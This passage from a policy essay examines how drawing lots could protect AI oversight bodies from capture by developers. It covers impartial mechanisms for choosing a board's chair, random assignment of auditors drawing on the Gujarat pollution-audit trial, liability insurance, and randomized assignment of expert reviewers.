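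Rejections before the lot are also easier to examine. An accreditor who strikes 30 names from a pool does not know who would have been drawn, and outsiders can look for a pattern among the 30. An official who drops three of 12 people already drawn knows whose seats he is taking away, and three cases are too few for a statistical test. He should therefore have to justify each rejection with a reason from a list that the body published before the draw.

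For a single post that needs rare skill, such as chief inspector, the IETF's order, with the lot first, seems best. A committee of ten drawn by lot, with a cap on members from each employer, can compare candidates, which a draw cannot do. The confirming body should be allowed at most one rejection. For the nine-seat board, the lot fits better in the middle. An accrediting body could strike up to a quarter of the pool, the lot could then draw 12, and a second body with different appointers and funding could strike three. If no such second body exists, it would be safer to draw the nine members directly, so that nobody makes a choice after the lot.

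## Letting members choose a chair or successors without favouring themselves

An oversight body drawn by lot still has to choose a chair, and some bodies also choose their own successors. Either choice can undo the protection of the draw. The example board has a 9% chance of starting with a majority of the developer's supporters. If a new draw replaces the members after each term, the next board has the same 9% chance. But if the old members elect the new ones by majority vote, five supporters can fill all nine seats with other supporters, who can do the same when their own term ends. Staggering the terms, so that three seats come up each year, would only slow the takeover.

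### How Anthropic's trust fills its seats

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving when Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July 2026. A month later another trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. That left three trustees until Chris Stubbs joined in October, and one seat was still empty after he joined. If those three chose Stubbs by simple majority, two votes were enough to appoint him.

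Outsiders have had trouble finding out the voting rules. loops noted in early October that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on choosing trustees. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that trustees should be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. That limits who can become a trustee, but a majority could still choose only experts who agree with it.

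There is no evidence that a faction controls the trust, but the choice of trustees will probably matter more in future. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but the trust will be in charge once enough founders have gone. A faction could therefore win a majority of the trustees while the founders still hold most of the power, and gain control when enough of them leave.

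A self-renewing body could fill each vacancy by lot from an outside list and let sitting members reject at most one name, so that they no longer choose their own successors. It would still need a way to choose a chair. If its members also vote on renewing one another's terms, each votes while hoping to be renewed herself.

### Why an ordinary vote rewards dishonesty

Suppose the nine members of the example board, A to I, each name one colleague as chair.

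| Member | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

B beats A by five votes to four. A voted for B because she thought B would be the best chair. If she had named C instead, she and B would have tied on four votes each, and a coin toss would have given her an even chance of becoming chair.

A rule is impartial if no member's vote can affect that member's own chance of winning. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) studies such rules for groups whose members can name as many colleagues as they like, or none. It reports an earlier finding that an impartial rule without any element of chance must sometimes elect someone with no votes when other members have some, or someone with one vote when another member has the vote of everyone else in the group. Adding a lottery avoids the worst of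 these outcomes.

### The two-partition mechanism

The simplest impartial lottery has three steps.

1. Toss a fair coin for each member. Heads makes her a voter and tails makes her a candidate.
2. Count only the votes that voters gave to candidates.
3. Elect the candidate with the most counted votes, and settle ties by lot. If every coin came up heads, so that there are no candidates, choose anyone at random.

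A voter can't win, except in the rare case where votes play no part, and votes cast by candidates aren't counted. So a member can't improve her own chances by voting dishonestly.

The drawback is that many votes are not counted and the most popular member may not be eligible. Suppose she receives *d* votes in all. She has a 1/2 chance of becoming a candidate. If she does, an average of *d*/2 of her votes will count, and the winner must have at least as many counted votes as she has. The winner's average support is therefore at least 1/2 × *d*/2, or a quarter of *d*. The guarantee can't be higher, because in a large group where only one person votes, that vote counts only if the coins make the person who cast it a voter and the person who received it a candidate, which happens with probability 1/4.

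Fischer and Klimm show that the mechanism does better when the most popular member receives more votes. The guarantee rises to 37.5% with two votes and to about 41% with four or five.

On the example board, B would become chair 41% of the time and A 34%. The other 25% of the time, the job would go to someone nobody had named, nearly always because the coin flips had made both A and B voters. The winner would have 3.4 votes on average, while B has five. That average is well above the guarantee, but few boards would accept a one in four chance of getting a chair whom no member had named.

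### The permutation mechanism

Fischer and Klimm's own method, the permutation mechanism, wastes fewer votes. It puts the members in random order and makes the first one the provisional leader. It then compares each new member with the current leader, counting only the votes of members earlier in the order, except the leader's. A newcomer with at least as many votes as the leader takes over, and whoever leads at the end wins.

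If the lot produces the order C, F, A, G, D, B, H, E, I, the example board's election goes as follows.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's counted votes | Leader's counted votes | Leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | C has 0 | F |
| A | 1 (from C) | F has 0 | A |
| G | 0 | A has 1 | A |
| D | 0 | A has 1 | A |
| B | 2 (from F and G) | A has 2 (from C and D) | B |
| H | 0 | B has 3 (from A, F and G) | B |
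| E | 0 | B has 4 | B |
| I | 0 | B has 4 | B |

A's vote for B counts only after B has overtaken her, when A can no longer win. The same is true of everyone, so the rule is impartial.

*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that the winner has, on average, at least half as many votes as the most popular member. Suppose *j* of that member's *d* supporters come before her in the order. When her turn comes, she has at least *j* − 1 counted votes, because at most one of her supporters can be the leader, whose vote does not count yet. If she takes the lead, that vote counts too, giving her *j*. If she doesn't, the leader must already have at least *j*. The leading total never falls, even when the leader changes, so the final winner has at least *j* votes. Every value of *j* from 0 to *d* is equally likely, so *j* averages *d*/2.

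No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner will have, on average, more than half as many votes as the member with the most. Suppose A and B vote for each other and nobody else votes. A rule that treats them alike can't give either of them more than a 50% chance. If B then withdraws her vote, impartiality requires her chance to stay the same. She is now the only member with any votes, but she still wins at most half the time. A rule that favours some members by name can't do better, because shuffling the names first would make it treat everyone alike without lowering its guarantee.

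The worst cases are unusual, and the example board does much better. B becomes chair 68% of the time and A the other 32%, and the winner has 4.7 votes on average. A's chance stays at 32% no matter whom she votes for. Drawing the chair by lot from the nine members would also be impartial, but the winner would have only one vote on average.

If every member has to vote, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12 of the most popular member's support, and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4. Bousquet and colleagues found that these limits come from elections in which even the most popular member has very few votes. If she has enough votes, their "slicing mechanism" can get arbitrarily close to her full support. It picks a small random sample of members who can vote but can't win, uses their votes to estimate the other members' popularity, and then compares those members in groups,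 starting with the least popular.

The number of votes needed depends on how close the designers want to get, not on the size of the group, but Bousquet and colleagues did not try to keep that number small. The method is therefore no use to a nine-member board, where nobody can get more than eight votes. It might suit a pool of 120 accredited people who choose a chief inspector from among themselves, though it would need testing at that size.

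### Friends can still vote for each other

Impartiality does not stop friends from voting for each other. If A and B agree to trade votes, each improves the other's chance of being chosen, even though neither can improve her own by voting. Such a bargain may even be easier to keep under an impartial rule than in an ordinary election, where A would be tempted to break her promise because voting for B could make her lose the post.

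The rule also works the same way whether a candidate's supporters are a faction or simply admirers. If B, F, G, H and I all sided with the developer, B would still become chair 68% of the time. Fischer and Klimm's result assumes that members care more about winning than about who wins if they don't. But the developer's supporters may not care which of them becomes chair, as long as one of them does. Impartial selection therefore protects better against personal ambition than against capture. It would suit a board whose members are independent but all want to be chair.

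### Gibbard's theorem

An even better rule would let nobody gain by voting dishonestly, including people who care about everyone's chances and not just their own. The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out how far this is possible in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). In his setting, each voter ranks all the candidates without ties, and the ballots determine each candidate's chance of winning. A rule is strategy-proof if a voter can never improve her average result with a false ranking, however the others vote and however strongly she prefers one candidate to another.

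Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over two kinds of simple rule, with odds that don't depend on the ballots. Under a "unilateral" rule, only one voter's ballot affects the result. Under a "duple" rule, at most two candidates, fixed before the vote, can win. With three or more candidates, a strategy-proof rule that always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first must draw one voter's ballot by lot and elect that voter's first choice.

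Voters do best by ranking candidates honestly under such a random ballot, because a voter's ranking matters only if an official draws it, and then her first choice wins. The drawback is that a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the voters, however much everyone else objects. If the pool of 120 chose a chief inspector this way, the developer's 36 supporters would have a 30% chance of electing their candidate, and a 97% chance of winning at least one of ten such elections. The Venetian procedure gives a faction of that size a lower chance, but it allows tactical voting.

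The permutation mechanism is not strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense, because a member who prefers E but sees that E has no support might name A to keep B out. The mechanism can do better than a random ballot at choosing popular winners because it removes only one reason for dishonesty, the wish to win the post oneself.

Dropping the requirement about unanimous first choices allows another rule that gives members no reason to vote dishonestly, and it may suit an oversight body better. An official draws two candidates by lot, and the members choose between them by majority vote. With only two candidates left, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Suppose three of ten candidates favour the developer, and 70% of the members prefer any of the other seven to those three. A developer's candidate wins only if the lot picks two of the three, which happens 6.7% of the time. However, the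 best candidate would reach the final vote only 20% of the time. The developer could also put forward more candidates, and with six of the ten it would win a third of the elections, so the list of candidates would need as much protection as any other pool.

### Making a random choice without a trusted source

All of these lotteries need a source of randomness that nobody controls. A board can normally use a public random seed. Computer scientists have also studied groups that have no outside source and can't use cryptography, so members must produce the randomness themselves through announcements. In the usual model, everyone hears every announcement, and honest members choose theirs at random. Corrupt members work together, have unlimited computing power, and can wait to hear the honest members' announcements in each round before making their own.

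Suppose each of nine members announces 0 or 1, and the group needs a single random result. If the result depends on whether the sum is odd or even, one corrupt member who speaks last decides it. Taking the majority is safer, though one corrupt member can still raise the chance of their preferred result from 50% to 64%, two to 77%, and three to 89%.

In *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that no formula can remove this problem in a single round. They define a member's influence as the chance that the result is still open after everyone else has announced a random 0 or 1, so that her announcement decides it. If *n* members take part and the formula produces a 1 with probability *p*, at least one member has an influence of at least

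*c* × *p*(1 − *p*) × log *n* / *n*

where *c* is a positive constant that is the same for every formula. Applying the theorem repeatedly shows that, for a formula with even odds, some group only slightly larger than *n*/log *n* can force the result it wants almost every time. More exactly, the group's size can be *n*/log *n* multiplied by any quantity that grows without limit, however slowly. As *n* grows, this becomes a smaller and smaller share of the members.

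The theorem is of little use for a board of nine, because it concerns what happens as groups become very large and leaves the constant unspecified. It also shows only that some group of this size can control the result, so an attacker would have to corrupt the right people. The simple majority calculation is a better guide for a small board, and its result is already cause for concern.

Choosing over several rounds can give much better protection. Fischer and Klimm describe the aim of leader election as choosing an honest member despite dishonest members' attempts to manipulate the choice. Uriel Feige's *Noncryptographic Selection Protocols* (1999) does this with a "lightest bin" method. Each member announces the number of a bin, and honest members pick theirs at random. Only the members in the bin with the fewest people stay in. They repeat this until a small group is left, which picks the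 leader by a separate procedure.

Suppose the pool of 120 uses four bins, and the 84 neutral people happen to split evenly, 21 in each. The developer's 36 supporters see this before they choose. If they all choose the same bin, it becomes the heaviest and they are eliminated. The best they can do is put nine people in each bin, which leaves them with the 30% share they started with, so seeing everyone else's choices first gains them nothing here.

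Feige proved that if honest members have a majority by some fixed margin, this method's chance of electing an honest leader stays above a positive figure that depends on the margin but not on the size of the group. No method in this model can give such a guarantee if half or more of the members are corrupt.

In a pool of 120, though, luck matters a lot. A fairly typical random split would put 16, 20, 23 and 25 neutral people in the four bins. The developer's supporters could then put about 14 of their own people in the bin with 16 and spread the rest so that the other bins were at least as full. After one round, their share would rise from 30% of the pool to nearly half of the surviving group.

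The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the process starts. A developer that bribed the leader after the election would defeat the method. "Honest" means only that a member follows the rules, so an honest leader could still be incompetent or sincerely agree with the developer.

Real committees can avoid most of these difficulties because they can do things the model rules out. Nine people in a room can write their numbers on paper and turn them over together, so nobody can react to the others. Members who never meet can use published hashes and a public lottery. Either method is simpler for an oversight body than Feige's and depends less on the size of the group.

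If three of a board's nine members side with the developer, even a perfectly fair draw will make one of them chair a third of the time. A board that chooses its chair by lot should therefore let a majority of its members remove the chair, and should not let the chair decide alone which cases the board hears.

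## Assigning auditors to AI developers by lot

An oversight board can't test every AI system itself, so it relies on auditors, whom developers now usually choose and pay. Random assignment would take that choice away from developers. The best evidence on how this might work comes from a trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where random assignment was one part of a larger reform.

### How a client-paid auditor learns to please

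*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the audit market in Gujarat produced lenient auditors without bribes. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator, and most of the factories in the paper's trial hired a private firm to do it. A factory that disliked one firm's report could hire another the next year, so a reputation for leniency brought in work.

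Lenient audits were also cheaper, since nobody needs to collect samples if both sides know beforehand that the report will show compliance. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so a firm that did the measurements properly could hardly compete.

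Dishonest audit firms had little to fear because the regulator thought audit reports were too unreliable to use and barely read them. The rules did require audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

AI auditors have even fewer potential clients. If five companies need audits, an auditor that offends one of them risks a fifth of its possible market. A developer also has subtler ways to get a favourable report than changing auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that when an assessment involves confidential information, developers can strongly influence its timing, its scope and what the auditor publishes. They call for standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for an urgent search for other ways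 to pay auditors.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors now

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make the largest developers "retain" an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

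Both the largest developers and somewhat smaller ones would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. They could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer could still decline to hire the same auditor again. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed verifiers to the regulator.

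The original bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version with two rivals that appeared by early December. None of the three is law. The revised bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies.

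Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a pilot programme with up to five approved verifiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A verifier's certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. A California bill that would have given companies stronger legal protection failed. Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

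Besides pledging employee-level access for outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in September 2026 in signing an accord with the White House, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. In December the parties agreed that each company would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Employee-level access would help an honest auditor a great deal, but it would benefit the public less if the company had picked an auditor who preferred not to look for problems.

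Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from the organisation it audits on a scale from 0 to 3. A separate firm paid by its client gets a 2, and they say most outside audits of algorithms are of this kind. A 3 requires that someone other than the client appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access, so an auditor hired by the AI developer can get at most a 2.

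Supporters of licensed verifiers expect the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest. Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted similar model legislation, praises the federal bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field". Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but that did not stop false reports. The threat may be even weaker for AI, because a verifier's work might fail in the field only when a disaster happens, and a government with only three licensed verifiers would hesitate to close one.

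### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible factories in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 factories by lot to a new four-part system for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
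3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the ordinary factories without telling the auditors that this could happen. Researchers could then compare what auditors reported under both systems with what the colleges found.

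Ordinary auditors were very unreliable. In the rechecks, 56% of readings were within the legal limits, compared with nearly 85% in the auditors' reports. Duflo and colleagues use this gap of 29 percentage points to estimate how often auditors falsely reported compliance. For one air pollutant, soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the reported readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

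Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 points to roughly 5, but did not disappear. For soot and dust, 39% of the reported readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors signing up for the new system. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories under the new system. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' readings with the rechecks. The result was in the same direction, but less certain because the sample was smaller.

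Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). The reduction came from the dirtiest factories and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings at the other factories. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

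The regulator's enforcement record explains why only the worst polluters reacted. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed what factories did only where someone was likely to act on them. The White House accord has no penalties, so accurate audits may do little to change what AI companies do unless their own boards or customers respond to the findings.

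Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the trial lasted only two years. With more time, the people doing the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### One package

The trial shows that the four parts worked in combination. It can't show how much assigning auditors by lot contributed, because every factory under the new system got all four parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately.

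The researchers have some evidence about two parts of the treatment, accuracy pay and rechecks, but not about assignment by lot. Reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently faced a recheck also reported more accurately at ordinary factories, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too. Both findings are weaker than the main results because the researchers did not randomise when accuracy pay began or which auditors had recently faced a recheck.

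The argument for assigning auditors by lot therefore rests mostly on logic. Without the lot, an auditor who wants to be rehired still gains from being lenient, even if someone sometimes checks his work. But the lot alone would not stop a factory from paying its assigned auditor on the side, and an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring would probably still invent numbers. The Gujarat results do not prove that random assignment works without the fixed fees and rechecks.

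The U.S. House of Representatives bill already contains parts of the package other than assignment by lot. It would charge large developers fees to run a register, and Congress could extend these fees to a central fund for auditors. It would also let the Commerce Department order a licensed verifier to reproduce an earlier finding at any time, which is close to a surprise recheck. To add assignment by lot, Congress would have to change the clause that lets developers choose their verifier, so that the department drew one at random from those with free capacity.

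### Three auditors, one of them lenient

Suppose a government has licensed three auditors for five AI developers, and half of the new models the auditors review have a serious fault. Two auditors are strict and find 80% of these faults, while the third is lenient and finds 20%.

Suppose two of three auditors are strict and one is lenient. If developers can choose, those with something to hide will go to the lenient auditor, and others may follow because that auditor is quicker and cheaper. The strict auditors then lose clients and have reason to relax their standards. If auditors are instead assigned by lot, with equal chances, the strict ones can expect two-thirds of the work however many faults they find.

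| Who reviews a faulty model | Chance that the fault comes to light |
|---|---|
| The lenient auditor, chosen by the developer | 20% |
| One auditor drawn by lot | 60% |
| Two auditors drawn by lot | 88% |

A single draw triples the chance of finding the fault, but each developer still has a one-in-three chance of getting the lenient auditor. With a new draw every six months, a developer has a 98% chance of getting her at least once in five years. As with a board, the draw should come after the developer has submitted its model.

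Drawing two auditors is much safer, because any pair drawn from these three includes at least one strict one. It doubles the work, however, and the 88% assumes that the auditors miss faults independently of each other. They may not. Auditors increasingly use AI systems to do their testing, and Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that two systems built on the same underlying model tend to have the same blind spots. In their formula, *n* auditors whose misses have a correlation of *ρ* are worth only

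*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two auditors are worth 1.33, and no number of them is worth more than two. A regulator that draws two auditors should therefore check that they don't test with the same model, and especially not with the model under review.

If there are only three auditors, two strict and one lenient, a developer could use conflict-of-interest rules to disqualify the strict ones. Giving one of them a consulting contract raises the chance that the lenient auditor is drawn from a third to a half. Hiring both leaves only the lenient auditor in the draw. The regulator could prevent this by barring licensed auditors from any other work for developers they might have to review.

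### Catching a biased auditor

When developers choose their auditors, a high pass rate could mean that an auditor is lenient or has unusually careful clients. If auditors are assigned by lot instead, each one reviews a random sample of the same developers, so over many reviews auditors with the same standards should find faults about equally often. An auditor who finds far fewer has either drawn unusually careful developers by chance or is missing faults.

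In the example, half of the reviews involve a serious fault. A strict auditor reports 80% of these faults, and so reports one in 40% of all reviews, while the lenient auditor reports one in 10%. A regulator might investigate any auditor who reports so few faults that a strict auditor would have less than a 5% chance of reporting that few. With five developers each reviewed twice a year, this test would take a long time to identify a lenient auditor.

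| Reviews by each auditor | Time needed | Number of faults that would trigger an investigation | Chance of catching the lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | None is low enough | 0% |
| 6 | 2 years | 0 | 53% |
| 10 | 3 years | 0 or 1 | 74% |
| 30 | 9 years | 7 or fewer | 99% |

In Gujarat a single audit team could review 15 factories a year, visiting each three times and measuring several pollutants on every visit. AI has too few developers to produce that much data. Even the table's figures are optimistic, because they count every review as a new case and depend on the regulator knowing how often a strict auditor finds faults. Ten reviews spread over five companies examine the same five safety teams repeatedly. If an auditor drew the most careful developer three times, she would look lenient even if she were strict. When all three auditors are strict, at least one would still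 come under suspicion about 13% of the time after ten reviews each.

An auditor who favours only one developer is even harder to detect, and this is the kind of bias that a developer trying to capture its overseers would pay for. Each auditor would review that developer about twice in three years, so collecting six such reviews from one auditor would take nine years.

One advantage of having few developers is that a regulator can recheck far more than 20% of the reviews. Suppose the rechecker is as good as a strict auditor. If one review in five were rechecked, the lenient auditor would have a missed fault exposed about once in five years. If every review were rechecked, this would happen about once a year for the lenient auditor and once in nearly four years for a strict one. Rechecks also compare two opinions of the same model, so differences between developers can't explain the result.

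However, a disagreement about an AI system is weaker evidence of misconduct than a false pollution reading, because honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, whereas a laboratory can measure the soot in a chimney. Rechecks will work best on findings that others can reproduce, such as whether a particular attack gets past the safeguards.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have a model built with known faults and send it to all three auditors as an ordinary case. The regulator would learn more from one such test than from several years of pass rates. Disguising the model would be difficult, since auditors who know the main developers well might recognise that none of them made it.

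### Learning costs, secrets and other work

A new auditor has to learn how a developer trains, tests and guards its models. If this takes three months, it takes up half of a six-month assignment but only an eighth of a two-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest for this reason that complex fields assign auditors for longer than a year. But longer assignments give auditors and developers time to become friendly. They also make bias harder to detect because there are fewer assignments to compare. With two-year terms, each of the three auditors would start only about eight assignments in ten years.

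A mixed arrangement seems better. Each developer could have a main auditor, drawn by lot for two years and barred from serving the same developer again immediately afterwards. A second auditor, drawn by a new lot for each major release, could recheck that release. The second auditor would need to understand only the parts of the main auditor's report that she was checking.

Developers will also object that choosing auditors by lot exposes their secrets to more firms. With a new draw among three firms every six months, there is a 74% chance that all three will have audited a given developer within three years. This matters because a leak of a model's weights could do more damage than a weak audit. Longer assignments would reduce the risk, as would some of the precautions the House bill allows in its yearly audits, such as requiring auditors to read sensitive material on site and limiting their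 note-taking. The bill also requires timely access to whatever is reasonably necessary, and it requires security rules for the licensed verifiers to be narrow. Auditors should report any rule that prevented them from doing their work, because a developer that can't choose its auditor has more reason to restrict what the auditor sees.

There may also be too few good auditors to assign by lot. If one firm is much better than the others at testing for biological risks, a plain draw may send it to the wrong developer, which is a reason to match auditors to developers by expertise before drawing lots. A private market might not even be needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

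Government inspectors don't depend on developers for fees, but they can grow close to the companies they visit, especially if they work inside them as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The government could assign teams to companies by lot and reassign them regularly the same way. Since 2015 China's central government has told agencies to choose both the inspectors and the firms they inspect at random. This suggests that inspector lotteries are practical on a very large scale, but it isn't evidence that they make inspections more honest.

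Auditors chosen by lot may also still hope for other work from developers, such as consulting contracts or jobs for their staff. American law already limits the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. In 2002, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported a stronger reform, compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation and lots both weaken an auditor's tie to a particular client, but they do little to stop an auditor from wanting to stay on good terms with the whole industry, which in AI may consist of five companies.

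### Mandatory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI proposes instead that governments require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Under the House bill, by contrast, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a disaster caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct.

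Random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the developer but gives it no particular reason to work hard, which is why Gujarat also needed rechecks and pay tied to accuracy. Insurance could give auditors that incentive without an official having to measure their accuracy.

Relying on insurers works best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, its insurer has about a 90% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without a claim. During that time, a careless insurer will look as good as a careful one and can charge less, so developers would have the same reason to seek leniency as the factories did.

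Insurers also care only about the losses they would have to cover. Suppose a policy pays up to $2 billion, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a better audit would cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would be worth $10 million a year to the insurer and $500 million a year to society as a whole, including the insurer. An insurer would therefore pay for far less scrutiny than the public needs. Some insurers may not want to sell such policies at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests that cover for the worst cases could be hard to find.

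The two remedies would probably work better together. A developer could choose its insurer but be assigned its auditor by lot. The insurer could use the audit to set its price, so it would want the audit to be accurate and might pay for its own rechecks. For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, however, the public would still depend mainly on the auditor.

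## Assigning expert reviewers and red teams at random

Auditors and other reviewers have different expertise, so an oversight body usually has to match them to cases. But if the best-qualified person always gets the case, a developer can predict who that will be and approach her beforehand. A reviewer who wants a particular case can also exaggerate her knowledge of the subject.

Scientific conferences have the same problem on a much larger scale, and computer scientists have studied it in detail. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 21,000 papers in its latest round, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026).

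### Bidding and collusion rings

Conference software scores how well each reviewer suits each paper. The score is based partly on how closely the paper matches the reviewer's own publications and partly on bidding, in which reviewers browse titles and abstracts and mark the papers they would like to review. The software then picks the assignment with the highest total score that gives every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

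Many peer reviewers have also submitted papers. In a collusion ring, they bid to review one another's papers and write favourable reviews of the ones they get. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a computing conference where investigators found such a ring. It also describes "torpedo reviewing", in which people bid to review papers they dislike in order to reject them. Reviewers friendly to one AI company could likewise volunteer to review a rival's model in order to reject it.

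In their simulation, based on data from a 2018 conference, a reviewer whose publications made her the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding. If she bid for that paper and marked herself uninterested in all the others, she always got it. Even the hundredth-best match got the paper more than a quarter of the time by bidding dishonestly in this way.

### Capping the chance of each match

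Jecmen and colleagues' remedy is to limit the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Let *S*(*r*, *p*) be the score of reviewer *r* for paper *p*, and *F*(*r*, *p*) the chance that she gets it. The organisers choose a cap *q*, and the software finds the chances that make the expected total score as high as possible:

maximise Σ *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*), summed over all reviewers and papers

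It must obey three rules.

- The chances for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs.
- The chances for each reviewer add up to no more than her maximum workload.
- No single chance is above *q*.

The software then draws an actual assignment. Drawing each match separately could leave a paper with no reviewer, so the software adjusts the chances in loops. In each loop, it raises some chances and lowers others by the same amount until at least one reaches 0% or 100%. It randomly picks which chances to raise, using odds that keep every chance the same on average. It repeats this until every match is settled.

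Suppose three reviewers must each take one of three AI cases, and the cap is one half. The table gives each reviewer's expertise on each case, out of ten, followed by her chance of being assigned it.

| Reviewer | Biology | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 2 (0%) |
| B | 4 (0%) | 8 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| C | 3 (50%) | 4 (0%) | 7 (50%) |

Without a cap, each reviewer would get her best subject, for a total score of 24. With the cap, the best available lottery is a coin toss between that assignment and one that scores 13, for an average of 18.5. A developer that has won over A can now count on her for the biology case only half the time, but otherwise the case goes to C, who knows little biology.

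### What the cap costs

The loss of 23% in this example is unusually high because nobody can replace A, whereas large conferences have many reviewers with similar knowledge. On the 2018 data, which covered 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a cap of one half kept 90.8% of the best possible score, a loss of 9.2%. Xing and Brian later put the method's loss at 5–15%. The loss depends on the cap and the pool, and Jecmen and colleagues plot it for caps from 10% to 100% at four conferences.

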